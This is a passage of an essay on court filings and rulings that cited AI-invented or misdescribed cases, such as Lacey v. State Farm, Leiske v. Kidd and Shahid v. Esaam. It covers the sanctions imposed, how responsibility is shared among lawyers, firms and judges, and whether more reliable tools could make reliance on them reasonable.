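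Some entries may not belong in such lists. Charlotin includes a few decisions in which someone alleged AI use but the court didn't confirm it. According to Newsroom America, a different tracker classed the Nebraska case as an AI incident, although its entry reported the lawyer's denial. The entry summarized the ruling accurately, but the court hadn't concluded that AI was involved.

### Legal research tools and real cases

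Schwartz used a general chatbot without search, but law firms have also been penalized for false citations in a brief prepared with products built for legal research. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer outlined a brief using Google's Gemini and two legal products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. He sent the outline to colleagues at another firm, who put its contents into the brief without checking them. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The retired judge overseeing the dispute wrote that the authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he looked them up. He ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000.

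In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit heard a similar explanation in *United States v. Farris*, where the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, the court replied that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Such tools make fewer errors of some kinds, but Magesh and colleagues found that they also cite real cases for claims the cases don't support.

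In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, a brief attributed some invented quotations to real cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* recounts how Richard Rollo drafted parts of the brief with Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself. The day after his opponents complained, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

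Removing quotation marks withdraws the claim that a court used certain words but leaves the claim that it held something, which is what matters to a judge who may have to follow the holding. The lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in Oregon, did something similar when they deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases were cited to support. Vaquill reports that the court called this a coverup.

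Rollo's side won the fee dispute without needing the false quotations, because its position was right on other grounds. He still had to pay the court 2,500 dollars.

### Who pays when several people were involved

Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed AI ethics training. The judge accepted these precautions as exceptional circumstances and spared the firm. In *Mata* the judge found no such circumstances and held the firm jointly responsible. A firm can therefore reduce its share of the responsibility by training its staff, but this leaves more of it with the person who signed, who would struggle to claim he was unaware of the risk.

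Local counsel are in a more awkward position. These lawyers are admitted to a particular court and file papers there for colleagues from elsewhere, often at short notice. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on three lawyers whom a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found to have broken professional rules over a brief citing authorities that AI had invented. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but not on the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors.

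That seems a fair result. The late brief made his failure to check more forgivable, but he had still signed it. Brandom's distinction between the duty to justify a claim and liability to punishment is useful here because the court could find that all three lawyers had failed in their duty and still punish them differently. LoDuca was in much the same position as local counsel, and might have received a lighter punishment if he had not made false statements to the court.

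Honesty after the filing matters in most of these cases. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In June the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months in *Lnu v. Blanche*, again suggesting that prompt disclosure might have helped them. A Colorado lawyer found the invented cases before his hearing, said nothing, and then falsely blamed an intern, deferring to someone who had never made the claim. Vaquill lists his penalty as a suspension of a year and a day, of which he served 90 days.

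Brinsa describes a similar excuse from an assistant US attorney, who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake but did not disclose that the false quotations in it came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

In England, a senior prosecutor decided in April 2026 to continue prosecuting a boy over something he allegedly did at age 11. Her written reasons referred three times to *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, which doesn't exist. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) relays a *Guardian* report that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search. She later said she had meant a real case decided 15 years earlier. The judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but found that the error did not affect the outcome. Rose notes in *CPS puts another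 fictitious case before High Court* (2026) that the prosecution service had cited a nonexistent case before.

Offering a real case afterwards may show that there was a good argument for the decision, but it doesn't show that the prosecutor relied on that case, and the question here is how she reached her decision. Inheritance therefore matters more for an official's reasons than for an advocate's brief, because an official has to explain why she used her power as she did, while an advocate only has to show the court that the law is on her client's side.

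### When the court itself cites an invented case

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial court signed an order in a divorce case that relied on two cases that didn't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, as lawyers there often do. When the wife appealed, his lawyer defended the order with more invented cases. The appeals court cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

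This is worse than an invented case in a brief, because a court order has authority whatever its reasons. If the wife had not appealed, the order would still have bound her, even though it rested on law that didn't exist. And if an appeal court made the same mistake in a published ruling, lower courts would have to follow a real precedent that rested on an invented one. This content-independence makes the law stable, but it also means that a bad citation can help create the rule it was supposed to report, whereas a false traffic survey doesn't change the amount of traffic.

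Judges' staff have used these tools too. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, explained to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee why they had withdrawn error-filled rulings. An intern in one judge's office had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in the other's had used Perplexity. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before their usual review.

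Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges, so no opponent can ask for sanctions when a ruling cites an invented case. The parties can ask the judge to correct the ruling or can appeal, which costs money and depends on their noticing the problem. A losing party has good reason to read the ruling closely, but may not be able to afford a lawyer to do so. The judge therefore has at least as strong a duty as the lawyers to open the cited cases, even though the penalties for failing to do so are weaker.

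### Better tools and reasonable reliance

The strict approach may not suit future tools. Rule 11 requires an inquiry that is reasonable "under the circumstances", which include the tool's reliability. Lawyers who read a case on Westlaw don't compare the text with the signed original at the courthouse, and nobody thinks them careless, because the database has a long record of reproducing opinions accurately. A retrieval-augmented model could earn the same trust. The American Bar Association's ethics guidance, which Vaquill quotes, already allows the amount of checking to depend on the tool and the task.

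This reply is strongest when the question is whether a cited case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free software from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that checks citations against more than 18 million in its database. People can also connect an AI assistant to the database so that it can look up cases. If software then copies the case name and reference from the database into the brief, the model cannot invent them.

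But such software also helps the lawyer check citations faster. Even if a tool invented only one in every thousand cases it cited, a firm that filed 5,000 citations a year could expect five invented cases. An automatic lookup would catch most of them in minutes. As the tools improve, trusting them becomes less risky, but skipping the check also becomes harder to justify.

It is harder to check whether a case says what a lawyer cites it for. Hicks warns that the lookup can't show this, and that it still takes a careful reading. Because a reading can take an hour, a more reliable tool could change what counts as a reasonable check. A lawyer might fairly trust a well-tested tool's summary of the fifth case cited for an undisputed rule, but she should read the case that her client's argument depends on, since the client is paying for her judgment. Hicks also cites a test by Harvey, a legal AI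 company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. They also sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up, an error that a lawyer wouldn't catch by opening the cited cases.

Reasonable reliance would excuse the lawyer but would not make the citation valid. If a tool with an excellent record invents a case and a court accepts that she had good reason to trust it, she escapes a penalty but still has to withdraw the citation and find other support for her argument. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new Florida rule requiring filings to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", which appears to leave less room than Rule 11 for a reasonable mistake.
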